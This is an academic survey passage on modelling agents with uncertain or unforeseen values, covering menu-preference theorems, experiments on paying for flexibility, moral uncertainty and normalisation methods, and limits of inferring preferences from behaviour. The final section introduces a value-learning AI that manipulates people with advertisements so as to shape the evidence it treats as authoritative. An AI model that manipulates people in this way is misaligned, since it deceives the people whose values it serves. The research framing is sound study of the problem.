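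Dekel and colleagues prove that this works in general. If every later preference obeys expected utility theory and the set is finite, only one set of later preferences fits her choices, apart from states that never affect them. The conditions for such a set to exist are mild. Her ranking of menus must be orderly and continuous, she must not be indifferent between all menus, and permission to toss a coin between the items on a menu must make no difference to her. For the utilities to add up, her ranking must also meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, applied to menus instead of single lotteries. (A corrigendum of 2007 strengthened the continuity condition for this last result.)

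These results don't depend on Kreps's second condition, so they also cover people who sometimes want fewer options. A dieter may prefer a restaurant without cake. Her set then includes a state in which cake tempts her, and that state counts against a menu rather than for it. With independence, each state gives her a reason for either flexibility or commitment, but not both. The size of the set is now meaningful too, because if adding options to a menu matters to one person whenever it matters to another, the first person's set includes all of the second's states.

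The result depends heavily on the restriction to expected utility, though. Suppose a man knows exactly what he will want later, but his later preference violates the independence condition. Dekel and colleagues note that in some such cases their method would still give him several subjective states, because several expected-utility preferences together can imitate a single preference that doesn't fit expected utility. A modeller who took these states at face value would wrongly conclude that his values were unsettled.

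### Likely futures and important ones

Even if an agent's choices determine a unique set of later preferences, they don't determine the probabilities of those preferences. The school-leaver's menu choices fit a probability of 0.5 for each candidate, but they fit equally well if u1 has a probability of 0.2 and utilities 2.5 times as large, while u2 has a probability of 0.8 and utilities 0.625 times as large. The music place then contributes 0.2 × 25 = 5 to a menu, as before, and the mathematics place contributes 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. If she pays to keep the music place open, an observer can't tell whether she thinks she will probably want it, or thinks she probably won't but would want it very badly if she did.

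Economists have found several ways to separate the two. Dekel and colleagues suggest using something whose value does not vary with the state. If a diner is unsure what he will feel like eating but knows how much he values money, money can serve as a common measure.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses public information instead. His example is a retailer who signs a supply contract before she knows whether demand will be high or low. Only she will learn the demand, but both parties will see whether consumer confidence is high or low. Suppose the two levels of confidence are equally likely, and consider a small improvement to the contract that helps her only if demand is high. If one unit of this improvement when confidence is high is worth as much to her as three units when confidence is low, then high demand must be three times as likely when confidence is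 high, because her profit from each unit is the same at both levels of confidence. If a similar comparison shows that low demand is half as likely when confidence is high, then the probability of high demand must be 0.6 when confidence is high and 0.2 when it is low.

The profit cancels only if confidence affects how likely each level of demand is but not how much she gains from it. Sadowski shows that this assumption does not restrict her choices between contracts, so those choices can't disprove it. It might well be wrong for a person with unsettled values. Good exam results could make the school-leaver more likely to discover that mathematics matters to her, and could also make it matter more.

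The most direct method is to watch what the agent eventually picks. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine her ranking of menus with the frequency of her later choices from them. If she holds both places and takes music 20% of the time, u1 has a probability of 0.2 and, of the utilities above, the larger ones fit. They prove that the two kinds of data together determine all the probabilities and put all the utilities on one scale, though the scale's unit and the zero point for each state remain arbitrary.

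But this result assumes that she has the odds right. Suppose she is overconfident in June and gives u1 a probability of 0.5, although she will choose music only 20% of the time. The method will assign her a belief of 0.2 and attribute her large deposit to a passion for music. Ahn and Sarver call this a normalisation and argue that it is better to base one on observed choices than on the assumption that utilities stay the same in every state. That is a reasonable defence of the convention, but her choices still aren't evidence that her forecast was accurate.

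### Replacing unforeseen events with foreseen payoffs

In the examples so far, the agent can describe her possible futures but doesn't know which one she will get. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, Kreps (1992) interpreted his theorem as also covering someone who cannot list what might happen to her, but knows that things she has never thought of may turn out to matter. Dekel and colleagues took this interpretation as the main motivation for their own work.

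Such a person cannot use Savage's framework as it stands, because it begins with a complete list of states of the world. But she cares about those states only because they affect how well each of her options would serve her, so she can treat each possible assignment of payoffs to her options as a state. On this view, the school-leaver only has to allow that something could put nursing at the top of her ranking, without imagining the patient or the night shift that might change her mind. Plenty of sensible behaviour looks like this. People keep savings for emergencies they couldn't name, and they avoid closing off options they have no particular plan to use.

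Dekel and colleagues are not sure that this is a theory of unforeseen contingencies, because an agent who foresees every payoff she might receive may not have failed to foresee anything. They write, "We remain agnostic on this point," and allow for two readings. On the literal reading, the agent herself thinks through her possible future utilities and weighs them, so she arguably has no truly unforeseen contingencies. On the "as if" reading, only the modeller does this. The agent may be unable to imagine the situations that the states represent, and the formula just summarises her choices. An earlier version of the paper had "unforeseen contingencies" in its title, but the published version refers to subjective states and mostly avoids the older phrase.

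The choice between the literal and "as if" readings has practical consequences. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that two parties who cannot describe future events can still write an optimal contract, provided that they can give probabilities to their possible future payoffs. Dekel and colleagues point out that the "as if" reading does not seem to justify this solution, because the parties would need to know the payoffs and not merely behave as though they did. A careers adviser who asked the school-leaver to write down her own candidate utility functions would face the same difficulty. The school-leaver could do it on the literal reading, but on the "as if" reading she might not recognise any of the functions a modeller could extract from her choices.

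### States the agent overlooked

A ranking of menus can't settle whether the agent has missed something, because she has no reason to pay for an option whose use she hasn't foreseen. Ahn and Sarver's second stage helps here too. They compare the futures she planned for with the choices she goes on to make, and use two conditions to connect them:

- If adding an option to a menu makes the menu strictly better in her eyes, she must sometimes choose that option from it.
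- If she sometimes chooses an option from a menu, and not just to break a tie, then adding it must have made the menu strictly better in her eyes.

Ahn and Sarver rule out ties in the second condition by requiring that she would still sometimes choose the option after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu. When both conditions hold, one set of states explains both stages. When only the first is guaranteed, her later choices may reveal a larger set of states than she planned for, and the extra states are those she overlooked.

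Imagine a thousand school-leavers just like this one. In June, none of them would pay anything to keep the nursing year open. By September, all four options happen to be open to all of them, and 450 choose music, 450 mathematics and 100 nursing. The first condition holds, since they sometimes use everything they were willing to pay for. The second fails because some of them chose nursing, which they had valued at nothing. The modeller can conclude that they overlooked a state with a probability of 0.1. But since nobody paid to keep nursing open, the modeller can't tell from the data how much those 100 would have lost without it.

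This improves on ranking menus alone, but it detects only one kind of gap, and only after the fact. It also can't distinguish a future the school-leavers had never thought of from one they had considered and confidently ruled out, because in both cases they would pay nothing for the nursing year. Reminding them that people sometimes come to care about nursing could separate the two cases, since someone who had never thought of that might change her plans, while someone who had ruled it out would learn nothing new.

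Ahn and Sarver recognise further limits. Their agent is completely unaware that she overlooks any states, so their analysis excludes someone who vaguely senses that her picture is incomplete, which is the kind of person Kreps had in mind. Verifying the conditions also takes a great many observations, but the agent should learn from the first surprise. After one September in which she unexpectedly wants to be a nurse, she will start to value keeping nursing open, and this will change the ranking of menus that the modeller was testing. Ahn and Sarver suspect that every choice-based account of unforeseen contingencies has this problem.

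An agent can also deviate in the opposite direction by paying for options she never uses. Ahn and Sarver suggest that she may value freedom of choice for its own sake. She may also have been wrong about what she would choose, like a diner who insists on a restaurant with salads but always orders steak.

### Paying for flexibility in an experiment

Dean and McNeill (2014) measured how often people pay to keep their options open. Their working paper, *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tests the theory published under the same main title. They recruited 239 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a High contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a Flex contract offered both targets, so a worker could stop at 20 or carry on to 50. Everyone worked under each contract once, then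 made a series of choices between contracts, with or without a small bonus, for a final session.

Workers who knew how they would feel about more sums should have valued Flex exactly as much as the better of the other two contracts, but many valued it more. Of the 124 people who passed the checks for careless answers, 35% gave up money both to have Flex instead of Low and to have it instead of High. If people had picked consistent rankings at random, the figure would have been 17%. When Dean and McNeill also varied the lower target, 48% showed this pattern at least once. Only 6% preferred a contract with fewer options. Almost half of the original participants failed the checks, for example by turning down a bonus larger than anything the contracts could pay. Including them raises the 35% to 43%, so the exclusions did not create the effect.

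The later choices mostly fitted Ahn and Sarver's two conditions. People who had paid to add a target were more likely to use it. Excluding people who were indifferent, 96% of those who used the low target had strictly preferred Flex to High, and 83% of those who used the high target had strictly preferred Flex to Low. Each person worked only once under each assigned contract, so Dean and McNeill had to estimate the frequencies by pooling people with similar preferences over contracts. This makes the test weaker than the theory requires, because a group of people who are each sure what they want but disagree with one another can look like a group of people who are all undecided.

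In a second experiment with 149 people, the high target in some contracts was either 30 or 70 sums, with equal probability, and workers found out which only after choosing a contract. More of them now paid for flexibility, which supports the claim that uncertainty causes this behaviour. But the added uncertainty was about the number of sums, not about what the workers valued. Dean and McNeill think that people in the first experiment were unsure how they would weigh effort against money. They argue against the alternative explanation, that people doubted they could finish in time, because few came close to the time limit and those who did were somewhat less keen on flexibility. Even if that is right, these workers were unsure how bored they would be in a few minutes, which is very different from being unsure whether music will matter to them in ten years.

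### What an "as if" theorem can support

The umbrella example illustrates the same point. The walker is unsure whether it will rain, so she would rather decide at the door than commit the night before. If the modeller forgets to include the weather, the theorem will give the walker two subjective states, one in which she prefers to carry an umbrella and one in which she doesn't, even though her values were settled all along. Before reading subjective states as candidate values, a modeller therefore has to account for the agent's uncertainty about facts, which requires knowing which facts matter to the agent.

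Subjective states also don't distinguish between kinds of value development. Suppose one school-leaver expects a summer of practice to show her what she has always cared about. Another expects her taste to change over the summer, depending on the friends she makes, and is happy to be guided by whatever she wants in September. Both give each outcome a probability of 0.5. In June, both value {music, mathematics} at 10 and each place alone at 5, so they will pay the same deposits. Kreps's formula includes how much an agent will value each option, but not how she came to value it. A school-leaver who had the whole mixture utility from the start would also pay both deposits.

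Despite these limits as an explanation, the theorem still helps justify using the model. Savage's theorem plays a similar role for beliefs. An economist can treat someone with consistent betting habits as having precise probabilities, without supposing that she has ever calculated one. Similarly, anyone who needs to predict or advise an agent with consistent views about menus can use a fixed set of utility functions, whether or not the agent has such a set in mind. Defenders of the model can also make this point when critics object that new values were never in the set.

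The agent's ranking of menus justifies only part of the model, though. She ranks all the menus in June, so her ranking describes how she is preparing for September but not what happens to her in between. A modeller can use it to find a candidate set and, with one of the extra assumptions above, a prior. The value learner also needs an evidence model, which the modeller can't derive from a ranking of menus with no histories attached. An agent could have the right candidates and a sensible prior and still treat a flattering remark from a music teacher as proof that u1 is her utility function.

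Dekel and colleagues hoped that their axioms would help critics as well as supporters. Daniel Ellsberg had challenged Savage by finding reasonable choices that one of Savage's axioms rules out. They thought a critic of subjective states should likewise look for a sensible response to unforeseen contingencies that their axioms forbid. They gave no example, but they suspected that one would challenge the assumption that the agent knows all of her feasible actions. The school-leaver has heard of nursing, so a modeller can ask what she would give up to keep that option open. If she has never heard of music therapy, she can't rank a menu that includes it, and a modeller can't tell from her ranking of the menus she does know whether she has allowed for it.

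## Choosing the candidates and putting them on one scale

Few modellers will have an agent's complete ranking of menus, so most have to choose the candidate utility functions themselves. They can write a short list by hand, define a family of functions with adjustable weights, borrow a list of moral theories or, at the extreme, give some probability to every computable utility function. They then have to put the candidates on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine what the agent should do.

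### A short list written by hand

The school-leaver's u1 and u2 are a hand-made list. Such a list can include any pattern of values that the modeller can put into numbers, and anyone can read it and object to it. However, it leaves out whatever nobody thought of. This list also leaves out the values between u1 and u2. Under each of them, she cares about only one of the two subjects, although she may well care about both.

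The prior on a hand-made list is usually a judgement, and modellers with no reason to favour any candidate often make them all equally likely. The result then depends on how they divide up the list. Suppose the modeller splits u2 into a candidate for pure mathematics and one for applied mathematics, both with u2's numbers, and gives each of the three candidates a probability of 1/3. The mathematics place is now worth 2/3 × 10 = 6.7 and the general course is still worth 6, so the school-leaver should choose mathematics, even though nothing about her has changed. The modeller should have divided u2's original 0.5 between its two versions.

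### Weights on named features

A weighted family fills in the values between the candidates. The modeller names some features, scores each option on them, and lets the weights vary. With u1 as the score for music and u2 as the score for mathematics, each weight w between 0 and 1 gives a candidate:

u_w(option) = w × u1(option) + (1 − w) × u2(option)

The robot in the assistance game had a candidate set like this, with a weight of θ on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples.

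If every w is equally likely, the average weight is 0.5, so the general course is still her best choice if she has to enrol today. But learning her values is worth much less than it was with only u1 and u2 on the list. If a summer of practice reveals w exactly, she will choose music when w is above 0.6, mathematics when it is below 0.4, and the general course otherwise. Averaged over all the weights, her best option is worth 7.6, so the summer is worth 1.6, compared with 4 under the shorter list. A modeller who picks the short list because it is simpler may therefore advise her to give up far too much to find out what she wants.

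The family contains infinitely many candidates, but they all give nursing a 0. None of them can express a value that depends on a feature nobody named. A weighted sum also can't capture features that matter only in combination, such as music she enjoys only in company, unless the modeller adds the combination as a separate feature.

The prior is usually a smooth spread of probability over the weights, which the modeller may base on what similar people have chosen. Even a flat prior favours some preferences over others, depending on which quantity it is flat over. If every value of w is equally likely, there is a 1/3 chance that music counts more than twice as much as mathematics. If every ratio of the two weights from 0 to 10 is equally likely, that chance is 4/5.

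### Why the agent values what she values

A table of utilities records how much an agent values each thing but not why. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an AI system needs to know why in order to predict a person's values in new situations. People care about many things without ever having had occasion to show it. Most people don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, and we can infer this without having watched them run from one, because they value their health and a scorpion threatens it. Statistics about other people can sometimes fill such gaps, as when a streaming service recommends a new band, but they can't help with an event that has no precedent.

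De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome, o, from its consequences:

V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of a further outcome, x. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and a vaccine lowers her chance of flu from 0.1 to 0.04. If she doesn't value the vaccine for its own sake, it is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she turns out to be immune, the vaccine is worth nothing to her, but a system that had seen her get vaccinated and recorded only the value of 6 would keep recommending it.

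The school-leaver's table has the same gap. It gives the music place a 10 whether she wants it for the orchestra or for the composition classes, but if the college disbands the orchestra, the utility should fall only in the first case.

This is a good argument against attaching utilities directly to options. It has less force against Dewey's value learner, whose candidates score complete histories. The probabilities in that agent's formula already reflect its beliefs about what leads to what, so it can work out the value of a means from the value of the end. The modeller should therefore try to define candidates over the things the agent wants for their own sake. This will help to predict new means to old ends, but not new ends. If the school-leaver comes to value nursing for itself, r(nursing) has changed, and nothing in the formula gives its new value. De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal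 with examples and neuroscience findings, but does not test it in a working system.

### Moral theories as candidates

Some people's uncertainty about values is moral. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The candidates here are moral theories, and her probability for each is her credence in it. Each theory gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that where the theories share a scale, she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

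EC(option) = Σ_T credence in T × choiceworthiness of the option on T

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.3 in a demanding theory on which giving is worth 10 and the meal 0, and a credence of 0.7 in a relaxed theory on which giving is worth 0 and the meal 1. Giving has an expected choiceworthiness of 3 and the meal 0.7, so she should give, even though she thinks the relaxed theory is probably right.

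Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, people follow whichever theory they find most credible, so she would choose the restaurant. One of the book's cases against this rule has the same structure as the school-leaver's choice. Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems sensible even though she is certain it isn't the best, but she could never arrive at it by following a single theory. My Favourite Theory's verdict also depends on how one divides up the theories. Under this rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival should follow utilitarianism, but if she learns that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 0.3, she should switch to the rival. Expected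 choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem, because the two versions still contribute 0.6 between them.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can give a probability to a moral theory even though it is presumably either true in all circumstances or false in all of them. They compare this to betting on the 1000th digit of π. The digit couldn't have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. They concede that this departs from standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth a probability of 1.

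A set of moral theories can cover choices the agent has never faced, because each theory has general principles. But it leaves out most of what the school-leaver wants to know, since she can't learn from any standard moral theory whether music or mathematics matters more to her. The agent also has to form her own prior by assessing the arguments, because MacAskill and colleagues set aside the question of how much credence each theory deserves.

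Some theories may also only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether such a theory could be believable. It could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it couldn't represent the bombing as much worse. The paper suggests giving such options a range of numbers instead of none. But a range can leave even a simple choice unsettled. If the general course is worth anything from 4 to 7 to the school-leaver and each specialist place is worth 5, she can no longer choose by comparing averages.

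### Believing a theory and expecting to believe it

A credence in a theory is a probability that the theory is correct. The probability that one will later hold the theory is a forecast about one's own psychology, and it can be very different. Suppose the school-leaver has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, on which people should bring about as much total wellbeing as they can. She has heard that 80% of the students at her university become convinced utilitarians, and she expects to be typical. Whether she should raise her credence to 0.8 now depends on why the students convert. Their conversion is some evidence for the theory if they are responding to good arguments, but not if they are copying people they admire.

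An agent who expects to learn only by Bayes' rule can't have a credence of 0.3 now and also give herself an 80% chance of ending up convinced. Her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, and an 80% chance of ending up convinced makes that average at least about 0.8. If she keeps her credence at 0.3, she must expect something other than evidence to change her mind.

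The distinction matters whenever she must make an irreversible choice now. When deciding today whether to sign away a tenth of her lifetime income to charity, she might refuse on a credence of 0.3 but agree on a forecast of 0.8. For self-discovery, the prior should be her probability that a utility function is already hers. A forecast is useful for planning around a change of taste, but entering it as a credence means assuming that whatever she comes to want will be right.

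### Why the units matter

The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the modeller could just as well have doubled every number in u2.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Average | u2 doubled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music place | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mathematics place | 0 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| General course | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Year of nursing work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her best immediate choice changes from the general course to mathematics, although she has the same two candidates with the same probabilities.

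The zero point is less troublesome. If u2's probability is fixed at one half, adding 100 to every number in u2 adds 50 to every average, so the ranking stays the same. But a value learner's probabilities depend on the history. If the learner can act to raise the expected probability of u2, the extra 100 gives it a reason to do so.

Using something the candidates agree on as a common measure can fail, because different points of agreement can give different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues show this with an example in which a drug will give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. On utilitarianism, an extra year has the same value whoever gets it. Prioritarianism gives more weight to people who are worse off, and in this example it values a life at the square root of its length in years. If the two women are alike, saving both is twice as good as saving one on both theories,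 so the value of saving the second woman could serve as the common measure. If both women are 16, saving the second is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, which gives an exchange rate of 1 to 9. If both are 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, so the rate is about 1 to 17.

The school-leaver might use money as her common measure, as the diner in Dekel and colleagues' example could. But money may matter less to her if u1 is her utility function, since someone who cares deeply about music might happily live on very little.

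### Giving each candidate the same spread

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) set each function's unit by the spread of its utilities. They favour variance normalisation, which rescales the candidates so that they all have the same variance (the average squared distance of a function's utilities from their mean).

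For u1, the four utilities are 10, 0, 6 and 0, with a mean of 4. Their distances from the mean are 6, −4, 2 and −4, so the variance is (36 + 16 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 18, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4.24. The doubled u2 has a mean of 8, a variance of 72 and a standard deviation of about 8.49. For each function, subtract the mean from every utility and divide by the standard deviation:

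| Option | u1 | Doubled u2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music place | 1.41 | −0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics place | −0.94 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| General course | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Year of nursing work | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

The general course is again best. The original u2 would have given the same table, so the modeller's choice of units no longer has any effect.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their case for using variance on a principle they call equal say, which is that equally credible theories should have equal influence on the agent's decisions. A function that gives every option the same number has no influence, so one can measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such function. With straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the correct measure, and other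 measures support other methods. Their second argument comes from voting theory. If a small increase in the agent's credence in any theory should improve her decisions by the same amount, as measured by that theory, then only variance normalisation meets this requirement.

Variance normalisation also handles some cases better than simply giving every candidate the same maximum and minimum. Suppose Sophie has a 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. If the theories share a maximum and a minimum, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one, so even with a 1% credence in the absolutist theory, she should tell the truth. Variance normalisation scales down the absolutist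 theory's values, because that theory puts almost every option at one extreme or the other.

Critics reply that it makes no sense to be fair to a theory. If a decision matters little under one candidate and a great deal under another, the model should reflect that difference. Equal influence is easier to defend when there is no fact about how the candidates compare, because then the decision can't be said to matter more under one than under another. The school-leaver's case may be different. If mathematics would matter to her twice as much as music would, the doubled numbers were right, and normalising them leads her to the wrong course.

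The result also depends on which options the modeller counts. Suppose a second university offers the school-leaver an identical mathematics place. The standard deviation of u1 falls to 4.12 and that of u2, on its original scale, rises to 4.49. Dividing by these makes the music place worth 1.21 and each mathematics place 1.11, so adding a second mathematics place has made music beat mathematics. To avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely she originally was to face them. They prove that any method of this type that resets the scale for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The single scale is much harder to use, but they accept this because they want a standard for correct decisions, whether or not anyone can apply it. It may be especially hard to use for an agent whose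 values are still forming, since she may know as little about her future options as about her future values.

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a further problem for methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation. They can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose the scale is reset for each decision, and an agent with three equally likely candidates receives three offers in turn. Each offer is worth 1 on two of the candidates and −10 on the third, and each candidate gets the −10 once. Because the agent has only two options, to accept or refuse, normalising makes every gain and loss the same size. The two small gains then outweigh the one large loss, so she accepts every time. Her total on each candidate is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. One scale covering all three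 offers would have led her to refuse them.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) replaces the average with an imaginary parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the agent does what the parliament would choose.

### Carr's proposal to do without theories

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that the agent should stop dividing her credence among theories. She should divide it among hypotheses about how valuable each option really is, and use these to calculate its expected value:

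EV(option) = Σ_v P(the option's true value is v) × v

On this approach, the school-leaver asks what a music place is really worth to her, compared with her other options. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it is worth 10 and a 0.5 chance that it is worth 0, so its expected value is 5. These numbers are all possible values of one quantity, so she does not need to convert one theory's units into another's.

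Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, objects that she still needs a reason to think her numbers share a unit. Someone might be unable to decide which philosopher to follow on eating fish, Peter Singer or W. D. Ross. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. Even if he ignores their theories and thinks only about the two functions, he has no reason to suppose that a 5 from Singer equals a 5 from Ross.

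Aboodi argues that the proposal can work when the agent builds every candidate herself from the same unit. In Aboodi's example, Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish. She feels that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, but suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. She first assumes that the feeling is sound. She sets a neutral act at 0 and eating the fish at 1, and puts avoiding it at −1 because she would be frustrated. She then assumes that the feeling is a prejudice and keeps the same unit. Avoiding the fish would frustrate her just as much, so it stays at −1, but eating it drops to −6. If the two assumptions are equally likely, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has −1, so she avoids it.

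Aboodi points out that Inti's method would work equally well if she thought of her two assumptions as moral theories. Her numbers are comparable because she kept one unit in mind throughout, so it is unclear how much Carr gains by leaving out theories.

The school-leaver can try the same thing with u1 and u2. If she is confident that an evening with her friends would be worth the same to her under both, she might use it as her unit and ask how many such evenings each place is worth. Her answers would show whether the 10 or the 20 was the right number for mathematics. She can't do this for nursing in June, because she doesn't yet understand what she would be rating.

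## Saying what counts as evidence about values

Besides the candidates, a prior and a common scale, the modeller needs an evidence model, the rule that gives each candidate a probability for every history. In the umbrella example, anyone who doubts the walker's figures for dark clouds and rain can keep a diary for a year and count. The school-leaver can't check her figures this way, because to learn how often an enjoyable summer of practice goes with u1, she would need cases in which somebody already knew that u1 was correct, and nobody can observe a utility directly. She can observe what she does, says and feels, but the modeller has to stipulate how those things bear on what she values.

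The earlier examples made this stipulation implicitly. If we say that the summer "will show her" whether u1 or u2 is hers, we assume that some ways the summer could go would give u1 a probability of 1. A modeller could assume something else, and nothing that happens in the summer could refute them.

### Reading values from choices

The school-leaver's choices are evidence about her values only if the modeller also assumes something about how her values lead to her choices. Suppose she has a free hour each evening and spends it on either the piano or mathematics problems. If the modeller assumes that she picks the subject she values more 90% of the time, one evening at the piano raises the probability of u1 from 0.5 to 0.9. But if her parents push her so hard that she would practise the piano on 60% of evenings even if u2 were her utility function, the same evening raises it only to 0.9 /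 (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Most programs that infer people's aims from their behaviour assume that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) object in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that human mistakes are systematic. For example, the school-leaver may love music and still put off practising. If the modeller treats each evening away from the piano as an independent slip with a 10% chance, they will conclude after three such evenings that the odds against u1 are 729 to 1.

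It would be better to learn her values and her way of choosing together from her behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate them. They describe a person by a reward function, which serves here as the utility function, and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if the modeller knows what she would do in every possible situation, for every reward function there is some planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

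The table gives four accounts of a school-leaver who behaves just as someone with u1 would if she always chose well.

| What she values | How she chooses | Her choice among the four options |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | Picks the best option | Music place |
| u1 with every sign reversed | Picks the worst option | Music place |
| Nothing | Does what she does regardless of her values | Music place |
| 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the best option | Music place |

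The accounts also agree about every other choice she could face, so watching her for longer won't help.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the reward function and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour, and the account on which she values nothing needs hardly any more than that. The account with reversed signs is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. A sensible account of a real person is likely to be much longer, because it has to record her biases in detail, including how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate and why it sways her less when she is buying wine.

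The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer. The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on that conjecture, because it arises in any language that can express a minus sign in a few symbols. This problem is bad enough by itself, since a program that got the sign wrong would work to give her the opposite of what she wants.

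Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows that rival accounts of the same behaviour can both be plausible. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by his confidence. She calls in both cases, although her aims are exact opposites. We would normally settle the question by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this already assumes a lot about how people act on what they know.

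Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Kreps's theorem about menus relies on the normative assumption that the agent will pick the best item when it later chooses from the menu. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

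### Asking her, and letting her think it over

The modeller could ask the school-leaver what she values, but then he needs to know how her answers depend on her values. She may say what her parents want to hear, or she may not know what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a survey study in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values.

Reflection might improve the school-leaver's answers, but it is an odd source of evidence because she can change her mind without observing anything new. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the independence condition. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some switched after hearing an argument for the other side. If the school-leaver switches in the same way, the modeller has to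 decide whether her first or second verdict is better evidence. Most people would favour the second if the argument was a good one and the first if a clever salesman had made it, which is sensible but is also a normative assumption.

### Felt reward as evidence

People often talk as if they were finding out about their values: "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it." On one account, pleasant and unpleasant feelings are evidence about a person's values rather than the values themselves, and people revise their beliefs about their values in response, just as they revise any other belief. A person can also come to value something more without feeling anything, for example when a doctor tells her it is good for her health.

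This account treats felt reward as evidence, so it predicts that people can explain it away, as they do with other evidence. Suppose the school-leaver feels wretched at a concert, either because music isn't what she cares about (u2) or because she has stage fright. Let each have a probability of 0.5, independently of the other, and suppose that either would certainly make her wretched and that nothing else would. Her misery then raises the probability of u2 to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. If she later learns that she has stage fright, the probability returns to 0.5, because stage fright alone would have made her feel just as bad. People do reason like this about their own reactions. For example, someone who recoils from an unfamiliar food may attribute the reaction to inborn disgust and try the dish anyway.

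Critics reply that people's desires can shift as they learn and think without getting closer to any fixed set of values. Saying that someone is learning about her values implies that there is a fact about them and that her beliefs are approaching it. But a teenager who gives up an ideal that he later finds embarrassing may simply have changed. Defenders of the account accept part of this objection. They claim only that people reason as though they had fixed values to discover, and leave open whether such values exist.

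The concession matters when people disagree about which feelings to explain away. Someone who stops enjoying singing while ill can say that the illness distorted her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is well. Both descriptions fit everything she has ever felt. Defenders answer that ordinary statistical models also contain useful quantities that the data don't completely fix. In the standard model of a gas, even a complete record of how fast every particle is moving leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. But this uncertainty is tiny, whereas two people who disagree about whether a drug reveals or distorts their values may disagree about nearly everything that follows. They could settle the dispute only by appealing to their evidence models, which are what they disagree about.

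### "Cake or Death"

A value learner acts as well as observes, so it can influence the evidence it later treats as authoritative. A program might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works out when a value learner has a reason to influence its evidence in this way.

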